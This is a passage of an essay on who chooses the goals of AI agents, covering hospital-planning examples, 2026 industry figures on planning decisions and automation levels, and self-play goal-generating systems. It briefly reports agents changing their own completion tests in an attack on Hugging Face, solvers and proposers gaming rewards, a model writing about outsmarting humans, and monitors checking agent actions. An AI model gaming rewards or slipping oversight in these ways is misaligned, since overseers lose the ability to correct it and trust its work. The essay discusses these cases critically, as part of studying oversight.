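Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about what contributes to our ends and not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for instance, doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, Wiggins (1976) pointed out that something can contribute to an end either by causing it, as a drug causes pain relief, or by being part of what the end consists in. If Anna wants her grandmother to have a nice birthday, lunch with her grandmother's two oldest friends would be the nice birthday itself more than a cause of it. Anna has to decide what would count as a nice birthday before she can ask how to bring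 it about.

Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, calls this step specification, and distinguishes it from applying a rule and from finding means. The ends people start with aren't strict universal rules, so they leave room for a narrower version. Anna might move from "a nice birthday" to "a lunch where she can hear everyone". Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, raises the problem of how to do this without being arbitrary. Part of the difficulty is that a person's other ends also affect the choice, and may conflict. Anna, for example, also wants to see the cousins and to avoid a quarrel with her brother.

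Aurel Kolnai stated the strongest version of this point in the title of his essay *Deliberation Is of Ends*. If two restaurants differ only in price, Anna mainly has to compare the prices. If one is cheaper but would exclude an uncle who uses a wheelchair, she has to think about how much she cares that he comes. John Dewey used "ends-in-view" for aims that guide what people do and that they revise as they learn what the means involve. On this view, Anna can properly change her aim when she learns that the garden party would cost two months' salary.

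When a machine specifies an end, it can fill in many of the details by finding out what people already prefer. Anna has preferences, and a good model of her would predict the version she would endorse. Drexler's "inferred preferences" rely on this. But if Anna has no settled preference, or if several people share the end and want different things, there is nothing definite to predict, and whoever fills in the end is choosing it.

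### Two plans for one waiting list

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients waiting for operations. Eighty need routine operations and wait 10 weeks. The other twenty, who include the sickest patients, need complex operations and wait 30 weeks. The average wait is 14 weeks. The board asks an AI planning service to bring the average down to 10 weeks, and the service finds two plans.

| | 80 routine patients | 20 complex patients | Average |
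|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 weeks | 30 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Plan A | 8 weeks | 18 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Plan B | 3 weeks | 38 weeks | 10 weeks |

Suppose Plan A shortens everyone's wait for surgery. Plan B costs £100,000 less, but it fills the operating theatres with quick routine cases and makes the patients who already wait longest wait another eight weeks. A system that considers only the average wait and the price will choose Plan B, and that choice is correct as means-ends reasoning.

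Most people would say that the board didn't mean that. But what did it mean? Let a week of waiting count *w* times as much for a complex patient as for a routine one. Plan A's weighted total is 80 × 8 + 20 × 18*w* = 640 + 360*w*, and Plan B's is 240 + 760*w*. Plan A saves the difference, 400(*w* − 1). If the board would pay £500 to spare a routine patient one week, Plan A is worth its extra cost when

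£500 × 400(*w* − 1) > £100,000

which means *w* > 1.5. Anyone who picks a plan on these terms has taken a position on whether *w* is above or below 1.5, even if they have never thought about it.

Plan B makes sense on some readings of the request. If the board wanted as many patients as possible to have their operation within a month, Plan B would achieve this for 80 of them and Plan A for none. If it wanted to shorten the longest wait, Plan A would be much better. "Cut waiting times" covers these aims, and even the board's more exact target of a 10-week average isn't enough to choose between the plans.

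Requests like this are common. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) observes that people tend to leave out what seems obvious to them but may not be obvious to the assistant. A board, for example, might never think to say "Don't make the sickest patients wait longer."

*AM-Bench* (2026) tested what happens when such information is missing or ambiguous, by altering the goal, context or constraints of fully specified tasks. Agents completed fewer tasks when the goal was unclear. When a constraint was unclear, they usually still finished the task but complied with the constraint less often. The second result is more worrying for the hospital, because the board has little reason to look further into a finished plan with the right average.

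*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts an agent's responses to a vague request into three kinds. The planning service might ask the board whether any group may wait longer. It might state its assumption, for example that only the average matters, and go ahead. Or it might show no sign of having noticed the gap. The board makes the choice in the first case and can still correct the assumption in the second. In the third, the service decides part of the end itself, and the board may never find out.

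### How far the division holds

The division "people set ends, machines set means" is accurate when the stated end covers everything people care about in the choice. Predicting how a protein folds comes close, since a researcher who wants an accurate structure seldom minds how the program found it. The division also needs limits on the means, such as whose computers an agent may use, and the agent has to respect them even when its task turns out to be impossible.

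For other work, one can ask the principal whether she minds which of two plans she gets when both meet the stated target equally well. If she does, part of the goal is still undecided, and whoever picks the plan will decide it. The hospital board needn't draw up the schedules itself, but it needs to know that the two plans would affect the sickest patients differently.

A large project contains thousands of such choices, and nobody can look at them all. An AI service that plans the project therefore has to decide which ones to raise, which requires a judgment about what matters. If the service reports only the average and the price, the board could approve Plan B without learning that twenty patients will wait eight weeks longer.

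## Who decides what in present work with AI agents

The hospital board and its planning service were hypothetical, but people now give agents real projects every day, and the companies that run the agents keep records of what the people and agents write. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures from these records. The figures are the best evidence so far on how people and agents divide decisions, though each company decided for itself what to count.

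### Planning and execution in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. A user describes what she wants, and the agent reads files, writes code and runs commands, then waits for her next instruction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026.

A language model read each transcript and listed every meaningful decision in it. The model sorted these into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code and language to write, which commands to run). It then assigned each decision to the user or to Claude, which gave the user's share of planning decisions and of execution decisions for each session.

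Suppose Anna uses Claude Code to make a web page where her cousins can say whether they are coming to a party. She decides that there should be a page, that it should ask about allergies, and that it is finished once a test reply from her phone arrives. Claude decides that replies should go into a spreadsheet rather than to her email. Anna has made three of the four planning decisions, or 75%. Claude then picks the programming language, writes the code for the form and for the spreadsheet, and chooses the commands, while Anna only says which folder to use. She has made one of the five execution decisions, or 20%.

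Anna is close to average. Across the sessions, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic summarizes this as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how to build it.

It makes sense to count "what counts as done" as planning, because an agent that picks its own finishing test can change the task, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. But planning also includes the choice of approach, which is mostly a choice of means (as far as one can separate means from ends), so the 70% isn't a share of goals. Take two imaginary users, Ben and Carla, whose sessions each contain ten planning decisions:

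| Planning decisions | Total | Made by Ben | Made by Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to do | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Which approach to take | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| What counts as done | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All planning | 10 | 7 | 7 |

Ben and Carla both score 70%, but Ben chose every goal of his session. Carla let Claude choose three of the four tasks in hers and was particular about the approach.

The method also credits each decision to only one side. If Claude offers Anna three designs and she picks the second, the classifier has to credit either Claude, which proposed it, or Anna, who chose it. And all decisions count equally toward a side's share, so deciding to have a page at all counts no more than deciding to ask about allergies.

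### How much users hand over

Sessions vary considerably around the averages, and in some Claude does most of the planning. A typical session has about four turns, and each prompt leads to about ten actions by Claude, sometimes more than a hundred. Claude took about eight actions per prompt in sessions where users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about sixteen in sessions where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

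Users who knew their subject handed over more work. Anthropic had Claude rate each user's apparent expertise at the task. A novice's prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's led to about twelve actions and 3,200 words. The rating depends on knowledge of the task rather than coding skill, so in Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if he can state exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce.

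Sessions with more expert users also had better results. Novice sessions reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. A session counted as a verified success if the classifier judged that the user had achieved her goal and there was at least one hard sign of it, such as passing tests. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value, which rules out some other explanations. Still, the expertise rating partly reflects how precisely the user gave directions and whether she corrected Claude or Claude corrected her. A session that goes badly may contain more corrections of the user, which would lower her rating, so part of the link could come from how Anthropic measured expertise.

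Still, the result fits with the economists' view that better tools benefit people who know what they want from them. It doesn't show that Claude would have chosen worse goals than the experts did, because "success" means achieving the user's goal, whatever it was. The classifier found no clear goal in about 7.7% of sessions. Anthropic reasonably excluded these from its success rates, though sessions in which people work out what they want while talking to Claude would be especially interesting here.

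### What the Claude Code figures leave out

The study covers only interactive sessions, in which a person exchanges messages with Claude. Anthropic says the non-interactive use it left out is a substantial share of activity. An interactive session starts with a typed request, so a person nearly always makes the first planning decision. If a program starts Claude every night to look for faults in a company's software, there may be no request from a person on a given night.

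Leaving out non-interactive runs probably raises the human share of planning decisions, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate by how much. If non-interactive runs contain 40% of all planning decisions and people make 30% of those, the overall human share falls from 70% to 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54%. But if someone has written detailed instructions for a program that runs nightly, people may make 70% of the planning decisions there too, and the overall share would stay at 70%.

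The labels are hard to check. Automatic logs confirmed some of them. For instance, over 90% of the sessions that the classifier labelled as creating or changing code did show code changes, but the logs don't record whose idea a change was. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agreed with a stronger reference model on the majority of sessions, which is fairly weak assurance. It also reports that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to establish which labels are correct. The 70% is therefore best read as a rough average.

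### Where OpenAI's agents spend their words

Programming sessions usually begin with something to build. AI companies now use agents heavily in their own research, which is more open-ended. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, describes this research in a list of more than sixty tasks. O*NET is a database of about 1,000 American occupations and their tasks. Economists use it to study automation, but its entries on computer research are too broad to show much about an AI laboratory. One such entry is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computers.

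Epoch's tasks fall into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. "Decide" is the phase closest to goal-setting, because it covers what to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources. Epoch also tried to separate out the tasks that require some research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them.

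OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of coding agents used by the company's researchers into these phases. It measures output in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Output grew in every category of work between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring runs grew notably afterwards. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of the output.

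The number of tokens an agent writes about a decision has little to do with the decision's importance, so a small share of planning tokens doesn't show that agents decide little. Suppose an agent writes 200 tokens recommending that a team drop one project and start another. The team agrees, and the agent writes 199,800 tokens of code for the new project. Planning makes up 0.1% of the agent's output, but it determined what the other 99.9% was for. An agent could also write a 50,000-token strategy memo that has no effect because nobody reads it.

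Planning's share of agents' output can also fall while agents plan more. If planning output triples and total output grows sixfold, the share halves. OpenAI counted only what agents wrote, so its total leaves out decisions that researchers reach in conversation. Measuring the fraction of decisions that agents make would require counting the human ones too.

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems. This is the company's own account, and the token counts are not evidence for or against it. As an example of a decision to stop, OpenAI says it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment after the Hugging Face attack. In August it also restricted work on Astra, a model it suspected of having critical hacking abilities.

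In the week after the August restriction, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work that OpenAI analysed. Increased use for other models offset about 85% of that fall. OpenAI thinks researchers had found other uses for the machines. So the company decided what had to stop, and people lower in the company chose what to do instead. Agents could take over many choices like theirs while the company's leaders keep the power to pause.

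OpenAI's figures on human help are more informative than its token counts. Over the six months before the report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But an intervention might be a hint about a bug or a decision that the task was no longer worth doing, and only the second involves deciding what to pursue. People also have more agents to supervise. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

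### What it means for AI to lead

Epoch also rated how far current AI automates each task on its list. The ratings, called automation levels, run from 0 to 5:

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | All the work |
| 1 | Occasional help, such as looking things up | The work, much as before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive the work and review everything |
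| 3 | Large parts of the task | Direct closely, make the calls and put the parts together |
| 4 | Most of the task, "from a high-level ask" | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5 | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch calls its ratings quite subjective and notes that future AI research may not resemble research done by people. Some tasks, such as writing a memo for colleagues, might disappear.

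Anthropic used the scale for its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In August, 26% of the company's AI research and development had reached level 4, meaning that Claude "led" it, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that over 90% of the work had reached at least level 3 and none had reached level 5. So roughly two thirds of the work was at level 3, where Claude did large parts under close human direction.

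A jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is very large, but level 4 work by definition starts from a request, so "leads" doesn't mean that Claude has begun to choose the direction. If Anna tells an agent to organise the whole party and it does everything well, the agent has led the work, but the party was still her idea. Anthropic could move every task from level 3 to level 4 without Claude choosing any of them.

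The exception is work that consists of choosing goals. If a manager asks Claude which of twelve projects to continue, and approves its ranking after a quick look, Claude has reached level 4 on a task from Epoch's "decide" phase. If a tenth of a laboratory's work is of this kind, a total of 26% could include all of it or none of it. A separate figure for each phase would therefore show more about goal-setting than the total.

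The two descriptions of Level 5 differ. In Epoch's rubric, AI does a task end to end with little or no human involvement, but the rubric doesn't specify who picked the task. In Mint's account of Anthropic's version, the system would also identify the problem and decide what work it requires, before developing, testing and deploying a solution. This would include noticing a possibility, proposing a goal and committing to it.

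The scale thus combines choosing a task with doing it unsupervised, and these can come apart:

| | A person supervises | Nobody supervises |
|---|---|---|
| A person chose the task | Level 4 | Level 5 for Epoch, not for Anthropic |
| AI chose the task | No clear level | Level 5 for both |

The case that doesn't clearly fit any level matters most here. An agent that looks through a laboratory's results, proposes the next ten experiments and waits for approval does much of the goal-setting. It doesn't quite fit level 4, because no one gave it a high-level request for any particular experiment, and it isn't at level 5, because a person approves its work. A company could hand over much of the proposing to such agents and still truthfully report that nothing had reached level 5.

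Anthropic also had its own models make the ratings, using Slack messages and other internal documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. The records may also be lopsided, because they capture everything an agent does but miss the ideas a researcher drops without writing them down.

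The same publication reports that in August about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and that over a month they made more than a billion decisions. An automatic monitor checked each decision before the agent acted, and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and passed about 50 cases a week to people. These checks look for dangerous behaviour rather than poor choices of project, and researchers separately supervise their own agents. But with so many decisions, nobody at Anthropic can look at most of what the agents decide.

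### Outside checks

Almost all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. The newest outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's researchers worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with access to internal data and staff.

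According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI use, but this estimate was also very uncertain. Staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI's help and not through fully autonomous contributions. However, METR saw "some signs" that autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

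That roughly agrees with the index, on which Claude did a great deal and nothing reached level 5. METR's result is weaker evidence about who chooses goals, because METR mainly asked how fast capabilities were growing and how much of the growth was due to AI. If agents do the work in half the time, a laboratory can double its pace while the same people choose the same kinds of projects. Someone also has to define a task clearly before it can be given to an agent as a well-defined one.

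In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Readers can't easily check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

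KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration in the company's AI development at the time.

Employees' own estimates don't help much either in measuring how much AI speeds up work. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model sped up their own work about twelvefold, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Staff had put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey on model use for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

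Outside laboratories and programming, much less is known about who decides. The AI Observatory, an independent project, combined seven datasets of chatbot conversations that people had agreed to share. MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026) reports the project's finding that the filter Anthropic uses to select work-related conversations would remove 48% of these, including a disproportionate share of the personal and sensitive ones. Studies of work use will mostly miss people who ask a chatbot whether to leave their jobs, though they are deciding what to pursue in a more serious sense than people who ask it to fix a web page.

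### Why present shares can't show what will last

The Claude Code study is decent evidence that people made most of the planning decisions in interactive programming in early 2026. It can't show why they did, and how long they will keep making those decisions depends on the reason.

The share of planning decisions that people make doesn't show why they make them. Suppose employees make 70% of these decisions at two software firms. At the first, they do so because Claude's plans are often bad. At the second, Claude's plans are fine, but a rule requires an employee to choose every project. If a new model plans much better, the first firm's share may drop to 30% within months, while the second firm's will stay at 70% until somebody changes the rule. The product's design also matters, because a person always has to start an agent that waits for a prompt.

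Anthropic expects the figures in its index to shift if AI companies coordinate to slow down development. Such a policy could change Claude's share of the work without changing what Claude can do.

The rise from under 1% to 26% is a reason to doubt that any present division of labour is stable. But the trend is in carrying out requests, so extending it can't replace a test of whether people or AI agents are better at choosing what to pursue.

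Anthropic suggests tracking the gap in success between experts and novices, on the grounds that a smaller gap would suggest models were starting to supply the judgment that users now bring. This seems reasonable, though a smaller gap could also mean that Claude had become better at asking novices what they want, in which case novices would still be choosing the goals.

A more direct record would show who proposed each goal, who approved it, and how often people rejected proposals. Suppose users rejected a third of Claude's proposals one year and almost none the next. Either the proposals would have improved or the users would have stopped reading them carefully, and somebody would have to check the results of the approved projects to find out which.

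## Systems that generate their own goals

Claude Code does nothing until someone sends it a request. Other systems pick their own goals, and researchers began building them long before language models could plan. A *self-generated goal* is one that a system sets for itself without being asked, using a built-in or learned criterion that a person may well have supplied. Most of these systems pick goals as practice, so that they can learn many skills without anyone having to plan what they practice.

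### The goal-generation loop

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) uses "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end", to describe agents that generate and pursue their own goals. It defines a goal as a compact representation of what to aim at, together with a function that measures progress towards it. For a kitchen robot, the goal of stacking cups might consist of the phrase "one cup on top of another" and a program that checks the camera image for that arrangement. Engineers normally supply both parts, but an autotelic agent has to produce the goals and measure its own progress.

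The robot repeatedly samples a goal, attempts it, measures the result, and updates both its skills and the odds of choosing each goal next time. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) describes the parts involved: a probability distribution over goals, a policy that chooses actions for the sampled goal, and a reward function that scores the attempt. Most of the goal-setting happens when the robot updates the odds. If it always sampled at random, it would waste much of its time on goals it can already achieve or that are still far too hard.

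### Learning progress

One popular criterion is to prefer goals at which competence is changing fastest. *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) defines learning progress as the change in a learner's measured performance. For a single goal *g*, this is

*LP*(*g*) = *m*(*θ*′, *g*) − *m*(*θ*, *g*)

Here *m* is the success rate, *θ* stands for the system's parameters before some practice, and *θ*′ for its parameters afterwards.

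Suppose the kitchen robot has three goals. Its designer reserves 30% of attempts for random choice and divides the rest in proportion to learning progress. The designer also ignores the sign of the change, so that the robot goes back to skills it is losing:

*P*(*g*) = 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.7 × |*LP*(*g*)| / (sum of |*LP*| over the three goals)

| Goal | Success before | Success now | Change | Share of next attempts |
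|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cup | 95% | 90% | −5 points | 24% |
| Stack two cups | 30% | 50% | +20 points | 66% |
| Pour water | 0% | 0% | 0 | 10% |

The robot now spends two thirds of its attempts on stacking. It tries pouring only at random, but those attempts are necessary because the robot can't detect progress at something it never tries. Some weeks later, its success rate is steady for picking up cups, up from 85% to 88% for stacking, and up from 5% to 17% for pouring. The three tasks then get 10%, 24% and 66% of its attempts, respectively, so the robot has shifted its focus to pouring without anyone telling it to. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (2022) calls this progression from easier to harder goals a self-curriculum.

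Some methods reward an agent for whatever it fails to predict. A robot that learns this way could get stuck in front of television static, which it can never predict. A robot rewarded for improving its predictions would soon leave, because it would make no progress on static.

But learning progress doesn't measure whether a goal is useful. If the robot could also aim to knock cups off the table, and its success rate at that rose from 10% to 40%, it would practise knocking cups off more than stacking.

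Measuring progress goal by goal also becomes impractical when there are thousands of goals. Earlier methods either worked poorly with large sets of goals or needed experts to sort them into categories. In *MAGELLAN* (2025), a language-model agent learns to predict its own progress from similarities in meaning between goals. For example, progress at watering tomatoes could raise its estimate for watering carrots before it has tried that. With these predictions, the agent mastered every goal in a large set.

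### Asking a language model what is interesting

A robot could learn to put a cup ten centimetres from the edge of the table, then eleven, then twelve. All of these goals are learnable, but hardly any are worth learning. *OMNI* (2023) proposed using a language model to filter them. Nobody has a formula for what is interesting, but language models have trained on a great deal of human writing, so the system uses one to judge which learnable tasks people would find interesting.

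*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) went further and had a model write new tasks as computer code. The system compared each new task with the most similar ones in its archive, and a model judged whether the new one was novel, surprising or worthwhile enough to add. Voyager, another system from this period, played Minecraft. According to *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), Voyager prompted a language model to produce its curriculum and stored the programs that worked as skills for later.

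These systems rest on the assumption that a language model is a good stand-in for human interest. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, a player chose one of six potions to attempt and then guessed its recipe. A surprise test at the end covered all six. The researchers promised no reward for learning the recipes, so people who explored did so largely out of interest.

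People brewed the right potion on 40% of their turns and scored 64% on the test for the same six potions. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the game, but their scores dropped sharply on the test because they had found a working recipe and kept repeating it. Most of the models chose easy potions more often than people did, and separate runs of the same model varied little. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, exploring in a fairly human way and scoring almost perfectly on the test.

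This is good evidence that those models, all from 2025 or earlier, were poor substitutes for people in this game. It is weaker evidence against *OMNI*, because the game shows what a model picks for itself, while *OMNI* uses a model to judge what people would find interesting. A model that chooses differently from people may still be good at judging what interests them. Gemini's results also suggest that the gap between models and people may not last. Molinaro and colleagues also point out that choosing goals as people do isn't always desirable.

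### Setting problems for oneself

Chess programs can improve by playing against themselves. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to reasoning by having one language model both set programming puzzles and solve them.

As the proposer, the model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the correct output. As the solver, the model then has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that makes the program produce a given output, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. Python checks the answers, and the model learns from its rewards in both roles.

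The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on *s*, the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds:

*r* = 0 if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1, and *r* = 1 − *s* otherwise

If the solver makes eight attempts at each puzzle, a puzzle it solves six times earns the proposer a reward of 0.25, and one it solves twice earns 0.75. Puzzles it always or never solves earn nothing, since the solver learns nothing from them. The formula gives the highest reward, 0.875, for a puzzle the solver gets right exactly once, although Zhao and colleagues describe the scheme as favouring moderate difficulty.

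The training used no human-written puzzles apart from one trivial example, a program that returns its input. Even so, it raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on standard tests of coding and mathematics from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 problems that people had selected, scored 48.6. "Zero data" is a slight exaggeration, because the starting model had already learned from a huge amount of human text.

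In a test on a related model, training the proposer to set better puzzles accounted for only about a fifth of the gain. The full method raised the average score from 39.8 to 46.8, and the score still reached 45.4 when only the solver learned and the proposer just followed its prompt. Most of the gain seems to have come from solving a steady supply of new puzzles with checkable answers.

Later systems tried to make the proposer more useful, partly because its puzzles tend to become repetitive. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that proposers stagnate early in training. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a "diversity illusion", in which new puzzles look different but exercise the same reasoning skills. *Tool-R0* (2026), which applies self-play to software tool use, reports that improvement often levels off near the limit of the original model's knowledge.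 One remedy is to bring in outside material. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) cites SPICE, which writes questions about passages it retrieves from a collection of documents.

Another remedy is to give the proposer a target. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) start with a list of unsolved theorems. The model proposes easier problems and, in a third role, scores them by how relevant they are to the theorems and how clean and natural they look. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model had solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model given four attempts at each.

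*CompassPlay* (2026) goes back to learning progress. Two puzzles can be equally hard even though one would teach the solver far more. An earlier system named SOAR measures this directly by training a copy of the solver on some puzzles and checking how much it improves, but that takes a lot of computation. *CompassPlay* instead calculates the direction in which a puzzle would push the solver's parameters and compares it with the direction in which 32 mathematics problems, fixed in advance, would push them. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they are unrelated. Compared with the difficulty reward from *Absolute Zero*, this raised average accuracy by 1.5 percentage points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics.

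### Whether the human choice only moves up a level

All these systems need a criterion for a good goal, and so far their designers have supplied it:

| System | What makes a goal good | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen robot | Fast change in success | The formula and the list of goals |
| *OMNI* | Learnable, and interesting to people | The instruction to look for interest, and the writing the model learned from |
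| *Absolute Zero* | Solved sometimes but not always | The formula and three kinds of puzzle |
| Bailey and colleagues | Relevant to unsolved theorems, and natural | The theorems and the scoring instructions |
| *CompassPlay* | Teaches what 32 chosen problems teach | The 32 problems |

One can argue that people still decide what these systems pursue, because people choose the rule that the systems use to pick individual goals. The newer self-play systems support this argument, since some of their improvements come from adding material that people chose.

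But a choice at the upper level may settle very little at the lower one. Suppose Anna tells her party program to arrange whatever the family would enjoy, and it organises thirty events a year, including a camping trip in March. Anna chose the criterion, but she didn't choose the trip and may not have wanted it. *Absolute Zero*'s criterion fits on one line, and nobody could predict from it which puzzles the model will set. People still make a choice in such cases, but it decides less than choosing the goals themselves would, because the machine supplies much of the detail.

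### When the system learns the criterion

*MAGELLAN* learns to estimate progress, but its designers chose progress as the criterion for selecting goals. *OMNI* is harder to classify because its designers chose the word "interesting", while the model's training determined what the word means in practice. This criterion comes from people, as Drexler's inferred preferences do, but no person decided what it should contain.

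Cloos and colleagues put a coding agent on a simulated island and gave it no task. It had a body, some memory files, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. In their main experiment, thirteen agents running Claude Opus 4.7 spent thirty hours there, and the island reset every hour. One agent spelled its name in cubes, then invented a version of bowling. Another laid out a different figure on the ground in each of twenty-five consecutive sessions. Cloos and colleagues then asked these agents to get as many objects as possible onto the highest peak. The agents got 10.3 objects there on average, compared with 3.5 for agents new to the island. Six agents had discovered that a cube flies much higher if they throw it in mid-jump, which the island's designers didn't know.

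*A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes goal formulation in current systems as still largely specific to one domain. That description fits *Absolute Zero*, which sets only three kinds of puzzle, but the island agents generated a much wider range of goals.

The designers gave these agents no formula for judging which goals were good, but they did write a file that described each agent as curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without this file, but those agents still had some idea of what is worth doing on an island from the model's training. The claim that designers choose the criterion is weakest here, because the people who trained Claude influenced what it finds worth doing, but probably none of them decided it should like bowling.

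### When the system revises the criterion

One island agent claimed a juggling record of fifty catches. It then found from its log that the cube had never really left its hands, so it cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. In Colas and colleagues' terms, it had rewritten the function that measures success at its own goal.

In *Hyperagents* (2026), programs can rewrite both the part that does a task and the procedure by which they improve themselves. In *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), which builds on this work, a program's score is still its average result on a set list of tasks, and a fixed rule selects which version to modify next. The programs therefore cannot change what counts as improvement.

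A future system might be able to change its criterion for choosing goals too. It would then need a standard for preferring one criterion to another, and if it could revise that standard, it would need a further one. Defenders of the "up a level" argument can say that this series has to end at something the system didn't choose.

That seems right, but it is also true of people. Anna grew up caring about her grandmother without ever choosing to, and we still say that she set the goal of a birthday party. So the regress shows that no person or machine picks all of its own criteria, but not that a person picked the machine's. The machine's top criterion could be an accident of training that no designer intended or even knows about.

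There is a practical difference, though. Designers can usually inspect a machine's criterion and replace it, as long as they are still paying attention.

### When nobody reviews the goals

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied *Absolute Zero*-style self-play with and without a filter on the puzzles. The filter admitted a puzzle only if its program ran properly and gave the same output twice. With the filter, the model's accuracy at predicting outputs rose from about 14% to 67–71%, whichever reward they used. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% in every version.

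In some versions, the solver was rewarded for agreeing with its other attempts. Without the filter, its attempts agreed almost perfectly within about 200 steps, so it received very high rewards even though almost all of its answers were wrong.

The experiment suggests that something outside the model has to check the goals. It doesn't show that people have to do this, because the filter was a program. In a simpler programming language, where a program's output can't be ambiguous, solvers rewarded for correct answers didn't collapse without the filter, but they hardly improved.

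Running a puzzle's Python program twice can check that the puzzle has a definite answer, but not that the answer is worth having. This hardly matters for practice puzzles, but it matters a great deal for a hospital's priorities or a laboratory's research programme, where even that check is unavailable. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that where nothing can verify the answers, models that propose tasks tend to drift towards tidy, familiar ones and cannot reliably tell how hard a task is.

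A criterion can also go wrong in ways that show up only in the goals themselves. In a second experiment, *CompassPlay* had the proposer write new theorems, starting from one that the solver had already proved, and rewarded the proposer when the new proof taught the solver similar things. The proposer learned to copy, and by the 75th round, 96% of the theorems that qualified for a reward were near-copies of the original, many with only the names changed. The researchers noticed the copying, which the reward alone would not have revealed, and added a novelty factor to the reward.

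On the island, one agent wrote in its notes that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them. This was false, but nobody corrected it during the run, and the agent was later among the worst at building towers. Its towers got taller after the researchers deleted the note.

Choosing a criterion therefore gives people control only if someone reviews the resulting goals and can still change the criterion. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues report a worrying output from one model, which wrote while designing a puzzle that the aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call for continued oversight of such systems. But the system proposes 192 puzzles per training step, or 38,400 over 200 steps, and people can read only a small sample of them. The obvious way to pick out the goals that deserve their attention is to have another model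 rank them.

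## Judging which problems are worth pursuing

A model that ranks goals for people to review needs research taste, the skill of telling what is worth pursuing before the outcome is known. Researchers have tested this judgment better than any other involved in setting goals, because scientific work leaves records. Citations show how much other scientists used a paper, and the next year's papers show what a field chose to do, but someone has to try an idea to learn whether it works.

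### Training a judge on citations

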